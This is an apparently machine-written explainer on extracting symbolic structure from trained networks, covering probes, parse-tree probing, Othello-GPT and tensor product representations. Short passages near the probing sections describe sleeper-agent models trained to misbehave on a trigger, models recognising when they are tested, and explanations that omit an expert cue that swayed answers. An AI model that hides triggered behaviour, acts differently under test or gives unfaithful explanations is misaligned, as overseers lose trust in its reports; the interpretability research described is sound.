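# Extracting symbolic structure from trained neural networks

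## Symbols, vectors and what there is to extract

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights in small steps until the network's outputs fit the training examples. When the trained network runs on an input, it computes intermediate lists of numbers, its activations, and uses them to compute its output. Extracting symbolic structure means working back from the weights and activations to a description in discrete terms, such as a grammatical tree, a list of concepts, a machine with a handful of states or a short program. Most people who do this now work in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. The practice is older than that name, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point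 to work from the 1990s that turned recurrent networks into finite automata.

People have traditionally used symbols to describe arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Pāṇini developed a symbolic theory of language around 500 BCE, Aristotle formalised logic around 350 BCE, and Ada Lovelace based the first computer program on symbol manipulation in 1843. Where a linguist would draw a tree for a sentence, a neural network has a vector, a list of numbers that might begin 0.15, 0.30, −0.02 and continue for thousands of entries, with no visible symbols. Yet networks now do very well in these symbolic domains. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its language model Claude had written a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a formal language in which a computer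 checks every step. The work took 11 days and came to 13 million lines, with 29,500 intermediate theorems.

In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) consider three possibilities. A network might implement a traditional symbol system in its vectors, or it might work so differently that describing it in terms of symbols explains nothing. They think the truth most likely lies somewhere in between. Choosing among these possibilities requires a definition of "symbol system" strict enough that a network could fail to meet it.

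### What makes a system symbolic

*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) draws on earlier literature to define a symbol system. Such a system has tokens of arbitrary shape, such as marks on paper or events in a computer. Some tokens are atomic and others are strings of atoms. Explicit rules, which are themselves strings of tokens, determine how tokens combine. The rules operate on the tokens' shape, not their meaning, but the whole system still has a consistent interpretation in which strings stand for objects or states of affairs. The core features of the definition are discrete units, rules for combining them, and operations that depend on form.

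The standard example of an operation that depends on form is the rule for deriving P from any expression of the form P&Q, which Fodor and Pylyshyn discuss in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). The rule turns A&B into A, and (A∨B∨C)&(D∨E∨F) into (A∨B∨C), whatever the letters stand for. Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two machines that get from A&B to A. One applies the rule to expressions written on a tape. The other is a network in which a node labelled "A&B" excites a node labelled "A". On the tape, the expression A&B has A as a physical part, and the machine's behaviour depends on that part. The node labelled "A&B" has no such part, and the network would run the same without the labels, which belong only to the diagram. Anyone who extracts symbolic structure from a network also labels its parts, and so has to show that something inside the network has the structure of the label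 and that the network's behaviour depends on that structure.

Harnad requires a symbolic system to contain its rules as tokens, while Fodor and Pylyshyn allow the rules to be built into the wiring, as long as the system's representations have parts and its operations respond to how those parts fit together. Fodor and Pylyshyn call a system of such representations a language of thought. Their looser standard seems more useful for trained networks, since nobody expects to find rules written out in the weights.

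Behaviour can't settle whether a network meets either standard. Harnad points out that a thermostat turns the furnace on below 70 degrees and off above it without containing any such rule; it merely behaves in accordance with one. Language models raise the same difficulty. They build new combinations out of familiar elements (compositionality) and handle structures they never met in training (productivity), and both abilities used to count as signs of symbol processing. Griffiths and colleagues report that about 67% of the sentences generated by the early language model GPT-2 had a syntactic structure that no training sentence shared. They also report that a change of capitalisation or a misspelling can lead a model to respond unsafely to a dangerous request, which looks more piecemeal than rule-governed. Either a network with internal symbols or a good approximation without them could produce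 these results.

### What a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, so most of the tools are made for them. A transformer cuts its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. It then keeps one running vector per token position, called the residual stream. This vector has hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

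The network then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and each part adds its result to the running vector *h*:

h′ = h + Attn(h), then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

(The formulas leave out a rescaling step.) The residual stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that every layer reads from and writes to, and that does no processing itself. This makes a network much easier to analyze, because researchers can examine what each part contributed to the sum.

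An attention module consists of several attention heads that work in parallel to move information from one token position to another. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at the positions it can look back to, and converts the match scores into positive weights a₁, a₂, … that add up to one. It then computes the weighted sum of the values, a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, multiplies this by one more matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position.

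The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry of this intermediate vector (ReLU, for instance, replaces negative numbers with zero), and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original size. The entries of the intermediate vector are the neurons. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries. After the last layer, another matrix turns the vector into a score for every possible next token.

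### Features as directions

Single neurons are often poor candidates for discrete units. Some respond to one recognisable thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Single entries of the residual stream are no better, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the weight matrices to match would change the entries without changing the network's behaviour.

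Researchers therefore look for directions in activation space. Their working assumption is that a feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents, often corresponds to one such direction. The best-known example is word-vector arithmetic, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", as if one direction stood for gender and another for royalty. Under this assumption, an activation vector is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions, h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where each α is the strength of one feature on the current input. Projecting h onto φ₁ gives an estimate of α₁. Barez and colleagues consider the assumption a useful approximation that holds in some settings but has well-documented exceptions.

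A space with d dimensions can hold only d directions at right angles to each other, and a language model presumably needs far more features than that. The superposition hypothesis is that networks fit in more features by letting their directions overlap a little. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested whether a network could do this by training small networks to compress five features into a vector with two entries and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important ones, at right angles. It represented more of them when each feature was rarely active, using angles other than 90 degrees.

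Features can overlap with little error only if they are rarely active together. For example, suppose the directions of five features point at the corners of a regular pentagon. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, its two neighbours each get a false reading of 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) and the two far corners get −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negatives to zero leaves only feature 1, at a reduced 0.69. If features 1 and 3 are active together, their own readings fall to 0.19 each, while feature 2, which lies between them and is absent, reads 0.62. The same steps then leave only feature 2.

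Superposition can clearly occur in toy networks, but it remains a hypothesis for large language models, since polysemantic neurons can also arise in other ways.

### The binding problem

Representing features as directions can show which concepts are present, but not how they fit together. Suppose the vector for *cats* is [1.0, 0.5], for *chase* [−0.4, 1.2] and for *dogs* [2.0, −0.3], and the vector for a sentence is the sum of its words. Then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both come to [2.6, 1.4], because addition ignores order. The same problem arises with 4 − 7 and 7 − 4, or with "if P then Q" and "if Q then P". Cognitive scientists call the problem of tying each element to its position the binding problem.

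A transformer keeps a separate vector for each token, so it does not immediately lose word order. But to continue the sentence, it has to collect the relevant information about earlier words in the vector at the last position, and attention heads do this by taking weighted sums. The information that ties *cats* to the subject position must therefore already be in the summed vectors or in the weights.

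One solution is to use a separate direction for every pairing of word and position, such as one for *cats* as a subject and another for *cats* as an object. With 50,000 words and ten positions, this would require half a million directions, and nothing learned about *cats* as a subject would carry over to *cats* as an object. McCoy and colleagues think language models are unlikely to work this way, partly because there would be so many pairings. They test an alternative, the tensor product representation, which multiplies a vector for each element by a vector for its position and adds the products.

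### Present, used, and part of an algorithm

When a tool finds something that looks like a grammatical subject, a sum or a stack of open brackets, people use the finding to support three different claims: that the information is present in the activations, that the network uses it, and that the network carries out a particular algorithm. Much of the trouble in this literature comes from presenting evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

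A hypothetical network receives two digits, *a* and *b*, and outputs whether their sum is even or odd. Its internal vector has four entries: *a*, *b*, the parity of *a* (0 for even, 1 for odd) and the parity of *b*. The output depends only on the two parities. It is "even" if they match and "odd" otherwise.

A small model trained to predict the sum *a* + *b* from this vector will succeed perfectly, since it only has to add the first two entries, so the sum is present in the vector. But the network doesn't use it, since overwriting those two entries with any values leaves the network's answer unchanged.

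The network does use the parity of *a*, however. Given 3 and 4, it answers "odd", and if we change the entry for the parity of *a* from 1 to 0, it answers "even". It does not work by adding the digits and checking whether the sum is even. If it did, raising the stored *b* from 4 to 5, and so the stored sum from 7 to 8, would flip the answer, but the answer stays "odd". Adding and checking would still give the right answer on all hundred possible inputs, and it would predict the flip when we change the parity of *a*, because changing the parity of one digit changes the parity of the sum.

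The same problem arises in real networks, where it is harder to see. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) consider a language model that refuses harmful requests. If the activations at some layer predict refusal, then refusal is decodable from that layer. The layer doesn't necessarily compute refusal, because an earlier layer might encode another concept that affects both these activations and the refusal. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, then intervening there affects refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that this is the only refusal mechanism, or that the intervention will work against new jailbreaks.

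Editing a model's activations can clearly change its output without showing that the model uses the information the edit targets. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) prefaced multiple-choice questions with a sentence in which an expert endorsed a wrong option. This raised the rate at which three models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, though their explanations rarely mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh tested whether the computation behind the explanations nevertheless drew on the expert's choice. In the strongest case, a direction in the activations recovered the choice almost perfectly (R² of 0.95), and edits along it shifted the output more than edits along a random direction of similar geometry. Eftekharizadeh then fitted another direction by the same procedure but with the expert's choices scrambled, so that it could not encode which option the expert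 had named. Edits along this direction reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect, so most of the shift was not evidence that the model used that information. The model may still use it by some other route, and Eftekharizadeh concludes only that its use is "not established".

Some philosophers think representation requires use. Harding proposed in 2023 that a system represents a property only if it uses information about that property to perform a given task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a task makes such claims much less general. For the tools below, resolving this disagreement matters less than specifying the task in any claim that a network uses information.

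### The tools and the claims they can support

The table gives each tool's input and output, and the claims its results can bear on. For example, *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes a probe as a function that takes a network's activations at layer *l* and predicts some property of the input. Accurate predictions are evidence only that the activations contain information about that property. Tools that can support stronger claims usually do so through an added intervention, in which someone changes an activation and observes the effect on the output. Even then, the result may show less than it seems to. Joshi and colleagues note that if removing a circuit changes the behaviour, this does not show that the circuit is the only place where the behaviour could be located.

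| Tool | Input | Output | Claims it can bear on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations, with a label for each input | A small model that predicts the label | Present |
| Role-filler analysis | Activations, with a proposed set of elements and positions | An equation that rebuilds the activations from symbols | Present; used, if the network behaves as predicted on rebuilt or edited vectors |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations without labels | A large dictionary of directions, few of them active at once | Present; used, after interventions on single directions |
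| Circuit analysis | A network and a set of prompts for one task | A subset of its parts and connections | Used; algorithm, if tests also confirm what each part computes |
| Automaton extraction | A sequence model's internal states, or its answers to chosen strings | A machine with finitely many states | Algorithm, as a candidate that needs testing inside the network |
| Program extraction | Weights, activations or input-output pairs | Code or an equation | Algorithm, as a candidate that needs testing inside the network |
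| Verbal description | Activations or weights, or texts on which a feature is active | A statement in ordinary language | Present; used, only after a separate intervention |

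## Reading labels and trees from activations with probes

A probe tests whether a chosen property is present in a network's activations. It needs only inputs already labelled with that property, so it is easy to run on almost any network.

### Fitting a linear probe

Suppose we want to know whether a language model's activations contain the part of speech of each word. We take sentences in which linguists have tagged every word as a noun, a verb and so on, run the model on them, and save the activation vector *h* for each word at one layer. We then fit a small classifier to predict the tag from *h*, keeping the language model's weights fixed, and measure the classifier's accuracy on held-out sentences.

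The usual classifier is linear:

ŷ = softmax(W*h* + b)

The matrix W has one row per tag, so W*h* gives each tag a score, which is a weighted sum of the entries of *h*. The constants in b shift the scores, and the softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one. Fitting adjusts W and b until the correct tags get high probabilities. To predict a number, such as the latitude of a city, we leave out the softmax.

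If a linear probe succeeds, the property is present in *h* and can be read along fixed directions. Some researchers instead use an MLP probe, which has one or more hidden layers between *h* and the scores. It can find properties that the network encodes nonlinearly, but it can also compute more of the property itself instead of reading it from *h*. Failure of either probe proves little, because the property may be present in a form that the probe can't read.

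### Recovering a parse tree from distances

A part of speech describes one word, while a grammatical tree relates all the words in a sentence. In a dependency tree, each word except the root is linked to the word it depends on. In "the dog barked", *the* depends on *dog* and *dog* depends on *barked*, so the tree is a chain of three words. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them.

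Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for these distances in the geometry of the activations. Their probe consists of a single matrix B, which projects every word vector into a new space. The squared distance between words *i* and *j* in that space is

d² = ‖B(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖²

Training adjusts a single B to minimize the average gap between d² and the tree distance over all pairs of words within each sentence, across all the training sentences.

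Suppose B sends *the* to (0,0), *dog* to (1,0) and *barked* to (1,1). The squared distance is 1² + 0² = 1 from *the* to *dog*, 0² + 1² = 1 from *dog* to *barked*, and 1² + 1² = 2 from *the* to *barked*. These equal the path lengths in the chain.

Squared distances between words can match the path lengths in any tree if the space has enough dimensions. We can give each link a length of one and its own direction at right angles to all the others. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance between two words then equals the number of links between them. Ordinary distances can match the path lengths for three words linked in a chain only if the words lie on a straight line. They can't match them for a word with three neighbours, because every two of the neighbours would have to sit on exactly opposite sides of it.

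To parse a new sentence, we compute d² for every pair of words and build a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total distance that connects all the words. We can build it by going through the pairs from nearest to farthest and linking each pair unless that would close a loop. Here we add *the*–*dog* and *dog*–*barked*, and skip *the*–*barked* because those two words are already connected through *dog*. The distances needn't be exact. Values of 1.2, 0.8 and 1.9 would give the same tree. The links have no direction yet, so Hewitt and Manning trained another matrix to make the squared length of each projected vector match the word's depth below the root. In each linked pair, the deeper word is the dependent.

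On the large version of BERT, an early transformer, the probe placed 82.5% of the links correctly. Linking every word to the next one gets 48.9%, and the best baseline, a network with random weights on top of ordinary word vectors, reached 59.8%. The probe's accuracy stopped improving once the projected space had 64 or 128 dimensions, compared with 1,024 in BERT's vectors.

*A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) compared the probe with an ordinary parser of the same small size in nine languages. The parser placed more links correctly in seven of them, by 11.1 percentage points in English. Hewitt and Manning had expected a more powerful probe to do better. The result doesn't count against the narrow claim they were testing, that tree distance is a property of the whole space, but it does mean that 82.5% is a poor estimate of how much syntax someone could extract from BERT.

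More recently, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) examined which links the probe gets wrong. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, they fitted structural probes to Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large, then tested them on 80,000 generated sentences and on ordinary text. The probes tended to link words that stand close together. Putting three words between a subject and its verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", cut accuracy on the subject–verb link by about 40 percentage points. Deep nesting and extra nouns that could pass for the subject also lowered accuracy. On links ten levels down the tree in ordinary text, the probes did about as well as distances between the raw activations, which require no training. How predictable the words were made little difference, which is some evidence that the probes weren't just pairing words that usually occur together. Overall,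 the probes remained far more accurate than the baselines.

*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) also finds that accuracy falls as the words get farther apart and as the head of a relation (the word the other one depends on) varies more. It's unclear whether these errors come from the language models or the probes. The probes were trained on everyday text, where deep nesting is rare, so they may be missing structure that is there. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) still follows the 2019 method, with 64 dimensions, but compares the learned distances across carefully matched sentences.

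### The Othello board

Nobody disputes the state of a board game, whereas people disagree about the correct tree for a sentence. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps between two of the player's own. The training games were random sequences of legal moves, written as lists of squares. The network never received the rules or a picture of the board, but after training its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. The error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed from the training data all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, so the network wasn't repeating memorised games.

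They then fitted probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, not much better than the 27 to 29% on an untrained copy of the network. MLP probes with one hidden layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time. They concluded that the network represents the board non-linearly.

Two results make it less likely that such a probe worked out the board by itself from a record of the moves. The same kind of probe still had an error of at least 25% on the untrained copy of the network. Li and colleagues also adjusted the activations step by step until the probe read one chosen square as the opposite colour, then let the network continue. Its predictions mostly switched to the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

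The conclusion that the representation was non-linear depended on the labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move, which raised the accuracy of linear probes from about 75% to as much as 99.6%. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so if the network stores "mine" along one direction, the disc's value along it is positive on half of the turns and negative on the other half. No fixed weighted sum can turn this value into "black", but an MLP probe can by combining it with whose turn it is. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that a model's variables need not be the ones we expect. Any failed probe may therefore have been trained on labels that don't match the model's variables.

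The new directions also made the intervention much simpler. To flip a disc, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at each layer. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about the same as the older method's 0.12. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02. These results are good evidence that the network uses the board representation.

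The network doesn't rely only on its representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often computes the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Editing the board representation still changed the predictions late in the game, so several mechanisms probably work in parallel. When few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, a rough rule may be good enough.

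Part of the probes' accuracy doesn't require any tracking of the board. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) measured how well a classifier can label the squares using only the record of who placed a disc where, without working out the flips. For black/white/empty labels, this classifier gets 80% of the squares right. The linear probe gets 74%, so its score is no evidence that the network tracks flips. For mine/yours/empty labels, the classifier gets 81% and the linear probe gets 99%.

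Later work has extended the result to other networks. *MetaOthello* (2026) reports that linear probes can read the board in transformers trained on several variants of the rules at once. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) compares the representations of seven kinds of language model, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and also supports the claim that such models learn to represent the board. Probes usually treat each square separately, but *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) finds that the probes' directions share a structure in which squares and colours are distinct parts.

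### Could the probe have learned the property itself?

The worry about the MLP probe applies to probes in general. If an activation vector preserves the word's identity, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any labelling of words, whether or not the network uses that labelling.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. A control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays fixed, so if *dog* gets label 17, it has label 17 in every sentence. The network's training didn't depend on these labels, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

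The table shows their results for part-of-speech tagging, with 45 possible tags. They used the first layer of ELMo, a non-transformer language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP and the linear probe were almost equally accurate on real tags, but the MLP learned the random tags nearly as well, so we can infer very little about ELMo from its 97.3% accuracy. Even the linear probe memorised many of the random tags. Ranking layers by selectivity can also reverse their order by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They may have been more accurate on the first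 layer only because words are easier to identify there.

Control tasks show whether a probe could have scored well by memorising words, but they don't measure other shortcuts. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that a control task looks nothing like natural language. *Love* is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible strategy is to memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) uses a prompted language model as the probe. This probe reached 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective of those compared, but another test in the same paper pointed to the opposite conclusion. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to distrust a particular score, but it doesn't show that the property is absent.

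Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure of how much effort it takes to extract a property. Suppose a sender transmits the tags of 1,000 words to a receiver who already has the activation vectors. With 45 possible tags and no probe, each tag takes log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits, for a total of 5,500 bits. A probe that assigns probability *p* to the correct tag reduces this to −log₂ *p* bits, which is only 0.15 bits when *p* is 0.9. But the receiver needs the probe too. One solution is to send the first 100 tags without a probe, have both sides fit the same probe to them, use it to encode the next batch, refit it to everything sent so far, and continue. The description length is the total number of bits sent.

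A property that the activations encode simply has a short description, because the probe can learn it from a few examples. Random tags have a long description because the probe can't predict the tag of a word that wasn't in its training data. Two equally accurate probes can therefore give very different description lengths. Description length measures how accessible a property is better than accuracy does, and it avoids a hard choice between simple and complex probes. Like selectivity, it doesn't show whether the network uses the property.

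### Removing the property

Amnesic probing addresses use directly, by removing what the probe found and checking whether the network's behaviour changes. For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe has a single direction *w*. Barez and colleagues give the removal step, which subtracts the part of *h* that lies along *w*:

h̃ = *h* − (*h*·*w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

If *h* is (3,1) and *w* is (1,1), then *h*·*w* is 4 and ‖*w*‖² is 2, so we subtract 2*w* and get (1,−1). The same edit makes the probe's weighted sum 0 for every input, so this probe can no longer distinguish them. Another linear probe may still succeed using a different direction, so we fit a new probe, remove its direction, and repeat until linear probes can no longer predict the property. The network then continues from the edited vectors.

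On the toy parity network described earlier, this test would correctly indicate that the network doesn't use the sum, since removing it would change no answers. Results from real networks are harder to interpret. If performance drops, the network may have needed the property or something else that the projection also removed. A fair test should at least compare the drop with the effect of removing the same number of random directions, and Eftekharizadeh's scrambled-label experiment suggests that even this may be too lenient. Amnesic probing can support a claim that a network uses a property, but unchanged performance doesn't rule out use, because the network may rely on another copy of the property or a non-linear form that the projection didn't remove.

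We can also test probes by checking whether they pick out the parts that a network is known to need. In *Explaining the Explainer*, van Breda and Acar (2026) did this for a transformer that performs symbolic regression, which means writing an equation to fit numerical data. They first searched for circuits for operators such as sine, logarithm and addition by replacing the outputs of components and checking whether the network could still produce the operator. They then fitted probes to ten components inside each circuit and ten outside it, to predict whether the equation contained the operator.

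The probes did almost as well outside the circuits as inside. In one comparison for sine, average accuracy was 94% inside and 93% outside. Across 28 comparisons, the difference was statistically significant in only two, both for the logarithm. Average accuracy outside never fell below 88%. The test has weaknesses: the circuits covered 40 to 78% of the model, only 13 of the 28 passed all of van Breda and Acar's checks, and samples of ten components could easily miss small differences. Still, probe accuracy would have been almost no help in finding the components that write "sin". In this network, at least, probes mostly detected information that correlates with the output, whether or not the component mattered for producing it.

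### Probes on large language models today

Researchers now probe language models less for grammar than for properties such as truth, location, or whether the model is being tested. Most models in the published studies are small or old compared with the best systems of late 2026. The main development is that researchers have become stricter about what they conclude from a probe's score.

Garg reads every score against a floor, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is the best that anyone could do with the full input. The normalised score is

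U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For the black/white/empty Othello probe, this is (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30. For language models, Garg set the ceiling to 1, since nobody knows its true value, and computed the floor from short strings of letters or words in the text.

Some well-known probing results clearly exceed a text-only baseline, and others don't. Probes on Llama-2 can predict the coordinates of places around the world. Fragments of the place names alone explain 61% of the variance (an R² of 0.61), and the probes explain a good part of the rest. For places within New York City, the baseline R² is 0.33 and the published scores are 0.22 for the smaller model and 0.36 for the larger one, so the probes may reflect no more than borough names and street numbers. Probes that predict a user's age, gender, education or social status from a conversation score between 0.94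 and 0.98, and a classifier that sees only the text scores between 0.92 and 0.98. The conversations in that study were role-played to reveal these attributes, so the scores can't show whether the model represents them.

Truth probes are a more encouraging case. For statements about which of two numbers is larger, the wording alone almost completely predicts whether the statement is true. But probes fitted to these statements reached 97% accuracy on statements about Spanish–English translation, while a text classifier trained on the same data performed at chance. This is difficult to explain unless the activations contain some information about truth that is common to both kinds of statement.

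A probe can depend as much on the examples used to build it as on the model. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) studies probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Researchers usually build such a probe by taking the difference between the average activations on prompts that announce a test and those on prompts that look like ordinary use. Two published studies had conflicting results on whether the probe's score rises or falls with model size.

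Noël combined each of six wordings that announce a test with each of six that suggest ordinary use, keeping the task text identical. On four Qwen2.5 models, changing only the ordinary-use wording moved the correlation between score and model size from −0.82 to +0.94. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. The models rank differently under different wordings, so adding test items would hardly help, but averaging over many wordings would. Noël criticizes the measurement, and models may well represent that they are being tested.

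Probes can still be useful for monitoring, where the aim is to detect a state and it doesn't matter how the network uses it. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues tested a detector on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears, such as a particular year in the prompt. They built the detector from pairs of prompts such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes" or "no", without using the trigger or any examples of the bad behaviour. A random triggered input scored higher than a random ordinary one more than 99% of the time. They suggested that the two kinds of input lie so far apart in activation space that many directions would separate them. If that is right, the detector's success is no reason to think its direction represents danger.

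## Rebuilding representations from symbols and positions

A probe extracts one property from a vector and ignores the rest, whereas role-filler analysis uses a fixed equation to compute a whole vector from the input symbols and their positions. This vector then replaces the network's own. If the network still behaves as before, the equation has captured whatever the behaviour depended on in the original vector.

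### Multiplying fillers by roles

The equation must encode which element is in which position, which a plain sum of word vectors can't do. Smolensky (1990) proposed a way to do this in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, partly in response to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument that neural networks can't represent structured symbols adequately. A structure consists of fillers (its elements, such as *cats*) and roles (their positions, such as subject), each with its own vector. The tensor product of a filler *f* and a role *r*, written *f* ⊗ *r*, is a matrix that contains every entry of *f* multiplied by every entry of *r*. The sum of these matrices over all filler-role pairs is the structure's tensor product representation (TPR).

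This example represents *cats* as (1,0), *dogs* as (0,1), subject as (1,1) and object as (1,−1), and omits the verb. In the table, a semicolon separates the two rows of each matrix.

| Sentence | Subject pair | Object pair | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| cats chase dogs | cats ⊗ subject = [1, 1; 0, 0] | dogs ⊗ object = [0, 0; 1, −1] | [1, 1; 1, −1] |
| dogs chase cats | dogs ⊗ subject = [0, 0; 1, 1] | cats ⊗ object = [1, −1; 0, 0] | [1, −1; 1, 1] |

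The two word orders now have different encodings. To recover the subject, we multiply the sum by the vector (0.5,0.5), a step called unbinding. For the first sentence, the top row gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and the bottom row gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the result is (1,0), or *cats*. For the second sentence, the result is (0,1), or *dogs*. This works because multiplying *f* ⊗ *r* by a vector *u* gives *f* times the number *r*·*u*, and the dot product of (0.5,0.5) is 1 with the subject vector and 0 with the object vector. The vector (0.5,−0.5) recovers the object in the same way.

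Unbinding is exact if no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. When role vectors have only two entries, at most two roles can meet this condition. If we added a verb role of (1,0), its dot product with (0.5,0.5) would be 0.5, so the vector we recovered for the subject would also include half of the vector for *chase*. Real networks have much longer vectors, and unbinding can remain accurate when the roles overlap a little.

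A trained network is unlikely to use such tidy numbers or to arrange them in a matrix. McCoy and colleagues therefore test whether its activation vectors fit a looser form:

E = W(*f*₁ ⊗ *r*₁ + *f*₂ ⊗ *r*₂ + …) + b

Here W is a matrix that converts the flattened sum into a vector of the same length as the network's vectors, and b is a constant vector. W can also stretch and rotate the flattened sum or reorder its entries, so the structure may be present even if it isn't visible in the network's vectors. Without W, the sum could match vectors with 127 entries only if the filler vectors or the role vectors had one entry each, because 127 is prime.

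For 50,000 words and ten positions, this scheme needs 50,010 filler and role vectors, plus W and b, instead of 500,000 unrelated directions. It uses the same vector for *cats* in every position.

### Fitting the equation and swapping it in

McCoy and colleagues call their method DISCOVER, short for "Dissecting Compositionality in Vector Representations". They illustrate it with a recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time, that reverses lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. One half of the network, the encoder, compresses the list into a single vector E. The other half, the decoder, writes the output from E alone. The procedure has four steps:

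1. Choose a role scheme, which is a rule that assigns a role to each letter in the list.
2. Adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the equation's output is as close as possible to E, as measured by the mean squared error. The network's own weights stay fixed.
3. On new lists, give the decoder the equation's output in place of E, with no further training.
4. Count how often the decoder writes the entire output correctly. This share is the approximation accuracy.

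The choice of role scheme is a hypothesis about how the network represents position. McCoy and colleagues compared five.

| Role scheme | Role of M in Q M Z C | Number of roles |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | Second | 6 |
| Right-to-left | Third from last | 6 |
| Bidirectional | One letter before it, two after | 21 |
| Wickelroles | Between Q and Z | 729 |
| Bag-of-words | Present | 1 |

We would not expect an arbitrary network to fit any of these. With left-to-right roles, for instance, the encoding of Q M Z minus that of Q S plus that of V S must exactly equal the encoding of V M Z. Most functions from lists to vectors violate constraints like this one, so a good fit is informative.

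The main experiment covered three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and interleaving it by taking letters alternately from the start and the end (Q M Z V R becomes Q R M V Z). The lists had one to six letters. McCoy and colleagues trained ten networks for each task in each of four architectures: an MLP, a recurrent network, a standard transformer and a "bottleneck" transformer. A standard transformer's decoder can access a separate vector for each letter, so each vector may need to hold only one filler-role pair. The bottleneck version forces the whole list into the vector at the first position, which makes it a better test. The researchers fitted all five role schemes to each network, for a total of 600 fits.

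Bidirectional roles worked in every case, with average accuracy above 0.99 except in the bottleneck transformers that reversed lists, where it was 0.973. Left-to-right roles generally did better on copying and right-to-left roles on reversing, while neither worked for most interleaving networks. Bag-of-words roles failed on all three tasks, as expected, since the networks could not have solved them without storing order. Wickelroles always did worse than bidirectional roles despite having 35 times as many roles, so the results don't simply reflect the number of adjustable parameters.

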